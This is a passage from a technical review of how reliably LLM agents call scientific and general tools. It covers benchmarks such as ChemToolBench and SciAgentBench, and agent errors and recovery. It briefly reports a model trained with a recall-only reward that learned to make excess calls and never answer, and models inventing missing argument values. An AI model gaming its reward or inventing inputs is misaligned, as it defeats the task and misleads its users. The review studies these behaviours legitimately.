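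| Change | Task deviation | Specification mismatch | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | | | |
| Delete the descriptions of required parameters | 15.8 | 2.2 | 15.3 |
| Delete the usage examples | 18.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Substitute descriptions from unrelated tools | 26.0 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Swap the descriptions of two parameters | 19.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Reorder the descriptions | 19.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
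| State the wrong data types | 49.0 | 24.0 | 8.5 |
| **Request** | | | |
| Remove the first value | 51.3 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Remove the last value | 50.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Replace values with complicated phrases | 28.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Add distracting details that resemble the values | 19.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| **Results of earlier calls** | | | |
| Replace field names with "Object_1" and so on | 19.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
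| Add "ID_" to the front of identifiers | 18.3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Rewrite field names in camel case | 20.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Rewrite field names with underscores | 19.3 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Break the JSON format | 13.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |

These figures need a baseline, but *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* doesn't report a rerun with nothing changed. The closest substitute is its two changes to naming style, such as writing "hotelId" instead of "hotel_id", which should make little difference. GPT-4o-mini still deviated from its original calls in 19–20% of those runs. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, including valid calls that differed from the first ones. ToolLLaMA deviated in under 1% of runs under the same changes, so the baseline varies greatly between models.

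Most of the changes had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's task deviation, compared with a reference rate of 20%. Removing a value from the request had the biggest effect, because the model tended to make up a replacement. Stating the wrong data type was almost as harmful, although the model was often following documentation that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Deleting the descriptions of required parameters mainly led models to leave arguments out. This happened in 15% of GPT-4o-mini's runs, compared with 5% after a change of naming style, and in 22% of ToolLLaMA's, compared with under 1%. Usage examples made no difference to GPT-4o-mini but seem to have helped Qwen2.5-Plus, which deviated in 18% of runs without them and 7–9% after a change of naming style.

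None of these changes had much effect on invented parameter names, which appeared in at most 0.2% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and in 1–4% of Qwen2.5-Plus's. Strict schema enforcement would now prevent them.

Some runs succeeded even after a value the tool needed was deleted from the request. One request contained the phrase "Japanese language (ja)", and the tool needed the code "ja". Deleting the code did not cause a failure, because the request still made the language clear and the code for Japanese is common knowledge. In other runs, the agent found the missing value by calling another tool. When a scientific request leaves out a convention, an agent can also recover by inferring it from the request and its own knowledge or by calling another tool to find it.

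### How often one wrong argument spoils the answer

Wrong arguments would matter less if agents usually noticed them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether they do, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Each model attempted the same task twice, and in one run software intercepted the agent's first call and replaced an important argument with a wrong one, such as Manchester for London or one patient's identifier for another's. The altered call was still valid, like the BLAST search with the wrong program.

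Across 1,085 pairs of normal and altered runs by seven models, the error rate rose from 52% to 75%. This average understates the effect of the change, because in many runs the altered call never ran. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually wrote an answer without waiting for any tool, and failed about 95% of the tasks in both normal and altered runs. In the 376 pairs where every call in the altered run was valid, the error rate rose from 26% to 71%. The agents solved 277 of those tasks in the normal run, but got 186 of them (67%) wrong in the altered run. In most cases where a right answer became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

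An agent's own mistakes may do less harm than this, because Gurram chose arguments that mattered and some natural errors are trivial. They may also do more harm, because an agent that asked about London and received a result for Manchester has a clue that something went wrong, while an agent that filled in the wrong value because it didn't know the right one probably doesn't.

Incomplete documentation also caused errors in the clean runs. Gurram's standard prompt gave the tools' names and descriptions but not their parameter schemas, so models had to guess parameter names and wrote, for example, "duration" for "duration_minutes". When Gurram added the schemas in a rerun, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28% to 55%, although the tools were equally specialised in both conditions.

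Gurram also found that the benchmark's stored reference calls contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, for example by naming a different product. Scoring against those references would have lowered measured accuracy from 47% to 28%. A panel of three language-model judges underestimated the effect of a wrong argument, putting it at 2.5 percentage points instead of 22, mainly because the judges marked most answers wrong in both conditions. They saw only a description of the task, so they could not check whether a reported temperature was correct.

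### The cost of a large toolset

Several recent benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a group of related tools. Thousands of servers are available, so developers can easily give an agent far more tools than it needs.

Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026), in *HumanMCP*, measured how the number of available tools affects selection accuracy. They generated requests for about 2,800 tools in the style of five kinds of user, from novices who describe a problem to experts who name the tool. They then gave three small models 500 of these requests, each time offering the right tool among randomly chosen distractors. With 10 tools, all three models chose correctly about 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 92–94% with 50 tools and to about 88% with 100. Gemini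 2.0 Flash was still 87% accurate with 500 tools, but fell to 65% with 2,000.

This decline is much gentler than the fixed-score formula from the degradation theorem predicts. Under that formula, 98.4% accuracy with 10 tools would fall to 84% with 100 and about 3% with 2,000. As with retrievers, some requests seem easy however many tools there are.

Laddha and colleagues also tried narrowing the 2,000 tools to ten before Gemini chose. The last column of the table is Gemini's final accuracy divided by the share of shortlists that contained the right tool.

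| How the shortlist was made | Right tool on the list | Right tool chosen overall | Chosen when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 61% | 59% | 97% |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 75% | 68% | 90% |
| Similarity of meaning (MiniLM) | 88% | 76% | 87% |
| No shortlist, all 2,000 tools | 100% | 65% | 65% |

A good retriever improved results, but a poor one made them worse than having no retriever. Gemini was less accurate with the better shortlists, probably because they included tools for harder requests that keyword ranking had missed. Laddha and colleagues counted only one tool as correct per request, so some of the "wrong" choices in a collection from 308 servers may have been good alternatives.

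*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested complete tasks instead of single choices. Agents attempted 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising the news and saving it as a PDF, using 527 tools and a search function that they could call repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of the tasks when each search returned one tool, and 79% when it returned either five or ten. The gain from one tool to five amounts to 14 of the 95 tasks, which is statistically significant but not very precise. A language model judged success, and it agreed with human judges about 80% of the time.

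Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the 12 models in the main test. GPT-5 completed 53% of the tasks, and most of the others completed between 30% and 50%. Mo and colleagues also had people classify the failures of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Nearly half were retrieval errors, where the agent made a sensible search but didn't get the right tool. In one example, an agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the search missed the right tool because its documentation described extracting audio tracks. Incorrect calls to the right tool, such as writing "path name" for a parameter called "path", were a separate category.

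None of these tasks required specialised scientific knowledge, but small models' selection accuracy still fell by about ten percentage points when the number of random tools rose from 10 to 100. The chemistry toolkit in *CheMatAgent* has 137 tools, many of them closely related. An agent that picks the right chemistry tool 85% of the time may be doing no worse than a comparable model would with as many weather, travel and shopping tools.

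### Comparing subjects within one benchmark

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests several subjects in the same way, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the subject. Its 621 questions cover medicine and biology, finance, maps, video and the web, and include a set that combines subjects. An automated system wrote the questions from the results of real tool calls, then revised them until an agent with only web search could no longer answer them. GPT-5 answered 38% correctly using web search alone.

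Giving agents specialised tools improved their results on maps and video, but worsened them in medicine and biology, in finance and on the questions that combined subjects. In principle, agents can ignore a tool that doesn't help, so the losses suggest that they used the specialised tools when web search would have worked better, or used them incorrectly.

The size of the toolset only partly explains this pattern. Results got worse in finance, which has the most tools (29), and on questions that combined subjects. But agents did better with 20 map tools and worse with 15 medical ones. At first sight, the need for specialised knowledge explains the pattern better, because medicine and finance have more technical vocabulary and more obscure identifiers than maps and video. Among benchmarks that aren't purely scientific, this one provides some of the better evidence that specialised knowledge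 matters.

This is still weak evidence, because there are only five single-subject categories, with between 83 and 135 questions each, and they differ in more than the knowledge required. The web has a great deal of text about diseases and companies, so an agent that relies on a medical database may give up a good alternative. The web may have less useful text about the distance between two restaurants, in which case a map tool would help even an agent that uses it clumsily.

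The scores also measure whole answers, not tool use alone. Du and colleagues attribute 22.4% of failures to choosing the wrong tool or using a tool incorrectly, so more than three-quarters had other causes. The results would support the claim about specialised knowledge only if the losses in medicine and finance came largely from tool errors that a doctor or a financial analyst would not have made.

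## Benchmarks of scientific tool calls scored against reference calls

A benchmark that scores each tool call as well as the final answer can show where a scientific agent went wrong. The main one for chemistry is ChemToolBench, which Wu and colleagues built to train and test CheMatAgent. They also claimed that specialised knowledge causes agents' tool errors, so their data are a natural place to test that claim.

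### ChemToolBench: questions written backwards from calls

Of the 137 tools, 82 analyse materials and come from a package called pymatgen. The other 55 come from four smaller open-source collections and do things like look up a compound's number in the PubChem database, work out a molar mass or estimate how drug-like a molecule is. The benchmark's chemistry split uses these 55 tools and has 10,441 questions that need one call and 2,023 that need a chain of calls. The materials split uses the pymatgen tools and has 15,742 single-call questions and 1,623 that need a chain.

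Wu and colleagues produced the calls before the questions. They first collected sample values for every kind of parameter, including real compounds from PubChem, because language models kept producing the same few values when they had to invent them. For a single-call question, a language model received one tool and some sample values and wrote a call. The researchers ran the call to check it, or inspected it by hand if it used pymatgen. A model then wrote a question that the call would answer. For a chain, the model first picked a few related tools and sketched a task, then built the chain one call at a time, and finally wrote the question. People checked the results.

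Working backwards from the call to the question guarantees that every question has a reference call. It also means that the question contains whatever information the call needed, which greatly affects what the benchmark can measure.

### From one call to several

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The tool score is accuracy for single calls and F1 for chains.

| Questions | Tool score | Argument F1 | Answers passed |
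|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, one call | 93.2% | 95.5% | 86.9% |
| Chemistry, chain | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.0% |
| Materials, one call | 88.4% | 92.3% | – |
| Materials, chain | 49.4% | 46.8% | – |

The single-call and chained questions within each split share a subject and a set of tools, so a lack of chemical knowledge can't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini did so much worse on chained questions. That lack should have lowered its scores on single calls too.

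The chemistry chains average 3.15 calls, and GPT-4o-mini's score on them is close to the compounding formula's prediction (93.2% cubed is 81%) only by coincidence. The formula predicts the share of chains with no errors, whereas F1 counts calls one by one, so independent errors would leave it near 93% however long the chain. Even if one wrong call made every later call wrong, about 87% of the calls in a three-call chain would still be right. GPT-4o-mini did worse than that, so the chained questions must be harder in some other way. The retriever has to find several tools instead of one, and the model has to work out how many calls to make and in what order.

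Omitted calls seem to be the main problem in the materials chains. GPT-4o-mini's tool precision there was 61% and its recall 41%, so it made about two-thirds as many calls as the reference chains contain. The retriever may have missed tools among pymatgen's many similar functions, or the model may have stopped early or answered from memory, but the scores don't distinguish these causes.

Dividing argument F1 by tool F1 gives a rough estimate of how often the model filled in an argument correctly once it had the right tool, which is 91% for chemistry chains and 95% for materials chains. Most of the fall in argument F1 therefore came from wrong or missing calls rather than from errors in filling arguments.

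A drop of this size can occur even in chains of calls that require no science. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used tools that do simple arithmetic. At each step the model had to copy the last result into the next call and choose the next tool by whether that number was odd or even. They scored each step twice, once after a correct history and once after the model's own previous calls. In two-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 69% of steps right after a correct history and 59% after its own calls. In six-call chains, it got 57% and 18%. Larger models did far better, and Qwen 3.6 27B made no errors in 298 steps. The best models of December 2026 would therefore probably show a much smaller drop on ChemToolBench's chains than GPT-4o-mini did.

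Noorain and colleagues also found that part of the collapse comes from the scoring. Once a model had a wrong value, it could not reach the reference value for the next call, and none of the 869 steps taken from there counted as correct. When they rescored the runs to give credit for continuing correctly from the wrong value, an earlier mistake reduced Llama's accuracy by only about 15%. ChemToolBench penalises arguments in much the same way. An agent that looks up the wrong PubChem number and then correctly requests that compound's weight loses marks for both calls, although it made only one mistake.

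The need for specialised knowledge may still cause some errors. GPT-4o-mini was five points less accurate on single materials calls than on single chemistry calls, and pymatgen, the materials toolkit, is the more technical of the two. But accuracy fell much more between single calls and chains of calls, by 12 points in chemistry and 39 points in materials.

### CheMatAgent's search over possible calls

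To reduce these errors, Wu and colleagues split the work between two models. A policy model chooses the next tool or decides to answer, and an execution model fills in the arguments. They argue that planning requires understanding the whole task, while filling in arguments requires exact knowledge of one tool, and that a model with a narrower job has fewer options to get wrong.

The two models work inside a tree search, similar to the ones that Go programs use. Each branch of the tree is a partial record of calls and results, and the search grows the tree as follows:

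1. The policy model proposes several possible next calls. The execution model fills in their arguments and runs them, and if a call returns an error message, it tries again.
2. A third model, the process reward model, estimates how promising each new step is.
3. The search chooses which branch to extend by adding a bonus for rarely visited branches to each branch's estimated value.
4. The policy model plays the chosen branch through to a final answer. A fourth model, the outcome reward model, scores that answer, and the search updates the value of every step that led to it.

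The rule for choosing a branch is

$$\text{score} = V + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{1 + N_{\text{branch}}}}$$

where V is the branch's current value, N counts visits and C sets how strongly the search prefers unexplored branches. After an answer with reward R, each step's value moves towards it by (R − V)/N, which keeps a running average.

Wu and colleagues also trained the policy model on records from the search. These included runs in which a correct call followed an earlier mistake, so that the model would learn to carry on after an error. The table shows the effect on chained chemistry questions. It gives precision because argument recall is unavailable for the search.

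| Model | Method | Tool F1 | Argument precision | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Alone | 81.0% | 76.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Search | 84.3% | 88.5% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alone | 84.5% | 76.0% | 57.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Search | 88.0% | 86.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alone, untrained | 46.8% | 53.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alone, trained on reference calls | 92.7% | 83.9% | 55.0% |
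| Llama 3.1 8B | Search, fully trained | 92.5% | 92.4% | 72.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement in Llama's tool choice came from training, and search left it unchanged. Search mainly improved the arguments and, for Llama, the final answers. However, these results don't show that separating the models helped, because the search also retries failed calls and explores several routes before it answers, whereas a model working alone gets a single run. A fair test of the separation would need two models without search, which the table doesn't include.

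### Better calls without better answers

The trained Llama passed slightly fewer chained questions than GPT-4o-mini despite making better calls, though the gap of six questions out of 200 could easily be luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap on the single-call test, which had 1,044 questions. There, the trained Llama's calls returned the right data 94.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for GPT-4o-mini, but only 69% of its answers passed, compared with 87%. Llama often got the right data but failed to turn it into an answer that the judge accepted.

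Needless calls seem to do little harm to answers. Wu and colleagues trained another version of the same Llama without negative examples, and it made about 50% more calls than the reference chains contain. Its tool F1 was only 73%, but 57.5% of its answers passed, slightly more than for the version with a tool F1 of 93%. A low F1 on a scientific benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that the agent got the science wrong.

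### Transfer from chemistry to materials

Wu and colleagues also tested the chemistry-trained Llama on materials questions. It had not been trained on any pymatgen tools, but its tool F1 on chained questions rose from 29.6% to 75.0% and its argument F1 from 29.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4o-mini scored 49.4% and 46.8%. These results suggest that the model learned general knowledge about chemistry tools.

Llama seems to have learned mainly to write calls properly and to keep going until the chain was complete, on questions in the same style as the test questions, since one pipeline generated both splits. Before training, it made fewer than a third as many calls as the reference chains contained, and 39% of its calls were in an unreadable format. After training, it made about 95% as many calls as the reference, and only 6% were unreadable. On single calls, which require no chain planning, training raised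 tool accuracy only from 75.4% to 79.5%. That gain should have been much larger if Llama had mainly gained chemical knowledge.

The training couldn't have taught Llama pymatgen's conventions, but it still removed most of the errors on pymatgen chains, which is evidence against the strong form of Wu and colleagues' claim.

### One model instead of four

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, replaced the four models and the search with a single model that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it answers. They kept ChemToolBench's questions, tools and scoring. In their introduction, they repeat the view that chemistry tools are hard because they are specialised, and mention near-identical tools that rely on different assumptions.

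Dariani and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to reproduce 1,394 reference chains that end in a full written answer. In the second, it used reinforcement learning on 1,566 questions with real tools, and a program rewarded it for calls that matched the reference in both name and arguments. The reward had to penalise surplus calls because, when it covered only recall, the model learned to make 18 calls per question instead of about three, and in 97% of runs it used up its allowance without answering.

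The next table compares the two approaches on chained chemistry questions. Return F1 measures whether a call returned the same data as the reference call.

| Model | Method | Tool F1 | Return F1 | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Untrained, Wu and colleagues | 50.6% | 32.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Untrained, Dariani and colleagues | 85.6% | 76.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Four models with search | 90.8% | 81.1% | 67.3% |
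| Qwen 2.5 7B | One trained model | 95.8% | 88.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained, Wu and colleagues | 46.8% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained, Dariani and colleagues | 51.3% | 35.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four models with search | 92.5% | 85.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One trained model | 95.9% | 89.7% | 64.0% |

Dariani and colleagues conclude that the separation is unnecessary. The policy model's only job was to choose tools, and a single model of the same size chose them better. The single model also ran only once per question, while the search has to run several models many times. Search still had higher argument precision, though by only one point on Qwen.

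It also kept a large advantage in Llama's final answers. Dariani and colleagues point out that their reward scores only the calls, not the answer. Their intermediate results support this explanation. After the first stage of training, 69.5% of Llama's answers passed. Reinforcement learning then raised its tool F1 by about one point but lowered its pass rate to 64%.

The pass rates of the two approaches are not strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues report using GPT-4o as the judge, while Dariani and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with the same instructions. The search's score of 67.32% on Qwen can't come from a single pass through 200 questions, so Wu and colleagues either averaged several runs or left some questions out. The 1.2-point lead on Qwen means little, but the eight-point lead on Llama probably reflects a real difference.

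The table's two untrained Qwen rows use the same weights, with no added chemistry training, but tool F1 was 35 points higher in Dariani and colleagues' setup than in Wu and colleagues'. Dariani and colleagues gave the model one worked example, made it take one step at a time and let it read each result, including error messages, before the next call. In Wu and colleagues' test, barely half of Qwen's calls were readable. Untrained Qwen in Dariani and colleagues' setup also beat the 81% that GPT-4o-mini had scored in Wu and colleagues' test. Dariani and colleagues reused GPT-4o-mini's old scores instead of rerunning it, so nobody knows how much of its shortfall on chains would disappear in their setup.

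Llama gained much less, because the new setup led it to make more than twice as many calls as it needed. Prompting doesn't fix every small model, but it can change a score by more than any plausible gap in chemical knowledge could.

### Errors with gene databases

Two research groups built systems that query gene databases and read through the systems' failures by hand. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) connected Codex, an early code-writing model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). *Beyond GeneGPT* (Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2025) rebuilt the system with Qwen 2.5 models. In the final version, one agent chooses among tools and others write the calls.

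The databases share a small set of functions. One takes a search term, such as a gene's name, and returns numeric identifiers. Others take those identifiers and return records. The "db" argument sets which database to use, such as "gene" for genes or "omim" for OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic diseases. BLAST, the sequence search program, is a separate tool.

Both groups used the same 600 questions, of which 450 need one lookup and 150 need several. The table sorts the answers that lost marks.

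| Cause | Jin and colleagues, 2023 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 19 | 1 |
| Wrong arguments | 38 | 26 |
| Misread the result or the question | 48 | 2 |
| Database lacked the answer | 32 | 89 |
| Stopped too early | – | 2 |
| Other | 49 | 14 |
| **Total** | **186** | **134** |

Tool-selection errors seem to have almost vanished, but the two groups counted them differently. All 19 of Jin and colleagues' wrong-tool errors occurred on disease questions, where Codex searched the gene database instead of OMIM. Chen and colleagues class the same mistake as a wrong argument, because only the value of "db" changes. By their rule, Codex made no tool-selection errors and 57 argument errors. Either rule is defensible, because a developer could also offer the two databases as separate tools, so the split between selection and argument errors depends on how developers package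 the databases, not on the model's knowledge of genetics.

The OMIM mistakes are a fairly clear case of missing knowledge. Fifteen of the 19 came from one task, asking for the genes related to a disease. Jin and colleagues' counts match the scores of their shorter prompt, which had one worked example with the gene database and one with BLAST, but did not mention OMIM. Codex copied the pattern in those examples. A longer prompt that explained OMIM's purpose and showed an example raised the score on that task from 0.66 to 0.76.

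Codex lacked knowledge of how NCBI organises its records, which is different from knowledge of disease genetics. Jin and colleagues' other prompt experiments also suggest this. Codex failed every task when given only written documentation. When given only one worked example, about finding a gene's official name, it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except sequence alignment.

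Many of the argument errors also involve conventions. A common error was passing a search term where the function requires an identifier, which skips the lookup step. For a question about the genetic variant rs397784008, Codex passed the whole label as the identifier, although the database required only the number, without "rs". The goat query failed for a similar reason, because Ensembl uses Latin names. Thirty of Codex's 38 argument errors came from one multi-step task, which gave a DNA sequence and asked for the gene's other names.

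Chen and colleagues removed some of these errors by giving the model less to fill in. For example, Qwen sometimes left out a setting that sorts results by relevance, so the right gene could be missing from the few results it received. The documentation omitted this setting, although the examples used it. In the final system, code adds the setting.

Their results also offer some support for dividing the work among separate roles. On the multi-step questions, a single Qwen 32B model scored 0.60, and a system that used the same model in every role scored 0.79. On single lookups, they scored 0.84 and 0.85. The systems also differed in their prompts and automatic settings, so the gain can't all be attributed to the division. Still, the results are consistent with Dariani and colleagues' findings if separate roles mostly help models that haven't been trained on the task.

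A large share of the remaining failures came from a mismatch in genome versions rather than from tool errors. The benchmark expected positions in one version of the human genome, while NCBI often returned positions from another. Chen and colleagues attribute 49 failures on that alignment task, more than a third of their total, to a lack of information, and note that the system consistently found the right chromosome.

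### What the method can and cannot measure

ChemToolBench's questions often reveal which tools to use. One asks for a compound's PubChem identifier (CID) and then tells the agent to "obtain the molecular weight of this compound using the retrieved CID". The two reference tools are called "get_compound_CID" and "get_compound_MolecularWeight_by_CID", so a reader who knows no chemistry could match them to the question.

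Searching for exact tool names would miss this kind of leak, because the question paraphrases the names. The leak may be less common in benchmarks of everyday tools. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) masked tool names throughout StableToolBench, a general benchmark, and found only six mentions in the questions, but that count covers only exact names.

Models tend to call tools that share words with the question, even when those tools are wrong. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined cases in which three models should have called nothing. In every error, the model called a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the question. For instance, one model called "lawsuit_search" when asked about traffic laws in Texas. In ChemToolBench, the tool that shares words with the question is usually the right one, so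 the 93% accuracy on single calls is probably higher than an agent would achieve on a working chemist's questions.

As with Seal-Tools, writing questions from calls puts most argument values in the question, so the model rarely has to supply one from memory. The science is also often basic. The four most common tools in the chemistry chains look up a compound's identifier, look up its molecular weight, calculate a molar mass and derive a formula from percentages by mass. They account for roughly a third of all reference calls, and a good secondary-school student could do the chemistry in all four. ChemToolBench is therefore a weak test of its paper's claim, because errors on it are little evidence of missing expertise and high scores wouldn't show that a model has much.

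Accepting only one answer distorts the scores the other way. Two of those four tools, the molecular-weight lookup and the molar-mass calculator, give the same quantity, so an agent that uses the calculator where the reference used the lookup can report the right number and still lose marks. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), which pools tools from several benchmarks, acknowledges this one-to-many problem but argues that models should be able to pick the most precise match. That is reasonable when one tool fits better, such as a news search with a language setting for a request about Chinese news, but it doesn't help when two tools are equally good.

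Some reference answers are also out of date. Ten of the 55 chemistry tools query live services, and Dariani and colleagues found that the stored results of 57 out of 1,623 training questions no longer matched what the tools return. They removed those questions from training but did not change the test set. If the test set has a similar share of outdated answers, correct calls are marked wrong on about seven of its 200 questions.

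Nobody seems to have checked ChemToolBench's verdicts against expert judgement, but Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) did this for four general tool-calling benchmarks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Three experts reviewed 496 tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). In one task, an agent correctly gave the cost of a traveller's remaining flights as $708, but the benchmark marked it wrong because the answer wasn't $1,628, a total that included flights the traveller had asked to cancel. Eight of the 11 wrong verdicts on that benchmark were too harsh. Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench, the test of everyday tasks with 527 tools, 23 times with the same setup, and got scores between 58% and 77%.

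Leaked tool names raise scores on both single calls and chains, but a chain gives an agent more chances to take a sensible route that isn't in the reference and be marked wrong for it. Some of GPT-4o-mini's drop from single calls to chains may therefore come from the scoring.

*Crucible* (2026) introduces a chemistry benchmark that gives agents 75 tools. It draws its 1,078 test tasks from 18 existing sources, including a database of about 1.8 million reaction records, rather than generating questions from tool calls. A task built from a recorded reaction need not mention a tool, so the agent has to work out from the chemistry which calls to make.

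## Benchmarks of long scientific tasks: how agents fail and whether they recover

ChemToolBench's chains average about three calls, and its questions usually contain the values that the calls need. Scientists ask for longer tasks and specify less. Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to this by scoring the result of a whole task rather than the individual calls. An agent doesn't lose marks for a sensible route that isn't in the reference, but its score doesn't show which call went wrong. The researchers therefore also studied records of the agents' work, which show what agents do after a mistake.

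### SciAgentBench

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Each tool declares the types of its inputs and outputs, including scientific types such as protein structures and molecules written in SMILES, a text notation. These types prevent fewer errors than they seem to, because the model sends only text, numbers and lists, and the tool rebuilds the scientific object from them. For example, "CCO" is ethanol and "COC" is dimethyl ether. Both are valid SMILES strings with the same atoms, so a tool given the wrong one will return a correct answer for the wrong molecule.

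The accompanying benchmark, SciAgentBench, appeared in February 2026. It has 259 tasks with 1,134 sub-questions, and about 65% of the tasks include an image, such as a spectrum or a phase diagram. An agent solves a task only if it gets every sub-question right, which is demanding because tasks average 4.4 sub-questions.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by some of the 19 models, most of which date from 2025. The last three columns are for runs with tools.

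| Model | Without tools | With tools | Up to 3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 18.4 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 25.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 18.7 | 36.0 | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Average of all 19 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 16.4 |

The low scores partly result from how Shen and colleagues selected the tasks. They had four strong models, including GPT-5, attempt about 5,000 candidate tasks without tools, and dropped every task on which the four averaged more than 50%. They then kept only tasks that they could complete with the tools. Both steps also make tools look more useful than they would be on an ordinary sample of scientific problems, because the remaining tasks are ones that models tend to fail without tools and that can be solved with them.

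Compounding errors would produce a decline with task length like the one in the table, but longer tasks may also involve harder science. GPT-5 made only 3.4 tool calls per task on average, although 79% of the tasks need at least four steps. It must have worked out many of the steps without tools, so its failures on long tasks can't all be tool-call errors.

Models did worst in materials science and the life sciences, but the averages without tools suggest this does not show that specialised knowledge makes tool use harder.

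| Subject | Tasks | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 109 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| Chemistry | 81 | 23.7 | 30.8 |
| Materials science | 37 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Life sciences | 32 | 11.7 | 20.1 |

The models were already weakest in these two subjects before they had any tools, and tools helped most in the life sciences. If biology's tools were especially hard to use, they should have helped less than the tools in physics did. This is only rough evidence, since tools can produce a net gain even when agents make many errors with them, and there are only 32 life-science tasks.

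SciAgentBench is also a weak test of selection from a large toolkit. Shen and colleagues gave agents only the tools relevant to each task, so an agent typically chose from a handful rather than all 1,780. The tasks they describe in detail had four to seven tools each.

### What agents do after an error

Shen and colleagues analysed 6,617 failed calls and measured what the agent did next. The figures are typical values across the models.

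| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | After a failed call, how often the agent did something different | 32.9% |
| Tuning | When the agent retried the same tool with changed arguments, how often the retry worked | 6.6% |
| Switching | When the agent moved to a different tool or approach, how often the next step worked | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | After a failed call, how often the agent avoided repeating it and failing again | 35.7% |

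So the agent sent the same call again after about two-thirds of failed calls. The 6.6% covers only the cases in which it kept the tool and changed the arguments, so correcting an argument fixed an even smaller share of all failed calls on the next attempt, probably about 2% at most.

A failed correction doesn't always mean that a model lacks scientific knowledge. In one of the published runs, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find which visible wavelengths a thin film reflects most strongly. It asked one tool for a spectrum and gave the wavelength range as the text "380" and "750" instead of as numbers. The tool returned a type error, and Claude tried again with "380nm" and "750nm", which were even further from the required format. This counts as a failed correction, but fixing the error takes no knowledge of optics, and strict schema enforcement might well have prevented it. Claude had already got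 the right wavelengths from another tool, so its final answer was correct.

Some errors came from faulty tools. Shen and colleagues accepted any tool that passed at least 75% of its automated tests. In a task about swapping one plasmid (a small ring of DNA) for another in bacteria, Claude's first call failed because a database file was missing. Changing the arguments can't fix a broken tool, so failures like this lower the tuning rate but provide no evidence about the model.

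Stronger models also recover much more often than the typical values suggest. When Claude Sonnet 4 made a mistake in the second or third step, its next action was correct 40% of the time. This rate rose to 57% for mistakes in steps six and seven, dropped to 9% for the next two steps, and then rose to 63%. Shen and colleagues interpret the drop as a difficult middle phase, although it could be noise if few runs had errors at that point. The rate for Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low.

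The four measures miss some of the worst failures because they start from a call that returned an error. In one task, a small Qwen model had to find how much twisting force a steel rod inside an aluminium tube could bear. It correctly calculated the stresses for a trial force and needed only a little more arithmetic to get the answer. Instead, it kept requesting the same two stresses until it reached the limit of 50 rounds, and none of those calls returned an error.

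The measures also miss valid but wrong calls. In another task, agents had to count the chlorine atoms in a compound from an image of its mass spectrum. About a quarter of chlorine atoms are two units heavier than the rest, so a molecule with one chlorine atom produces a second peak about a third as high as the main one. With two chlorine atoms, the second peak is about two-thirds as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the image, passed a ratio of 0.65 to a tool and reported two chlorine atoms. GPT-5 passed 0.33 to the same tool and correctly reported one. The tool worked correctly both times, so neither call would appear among the 6,617 errors.

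### A later result with the same tools

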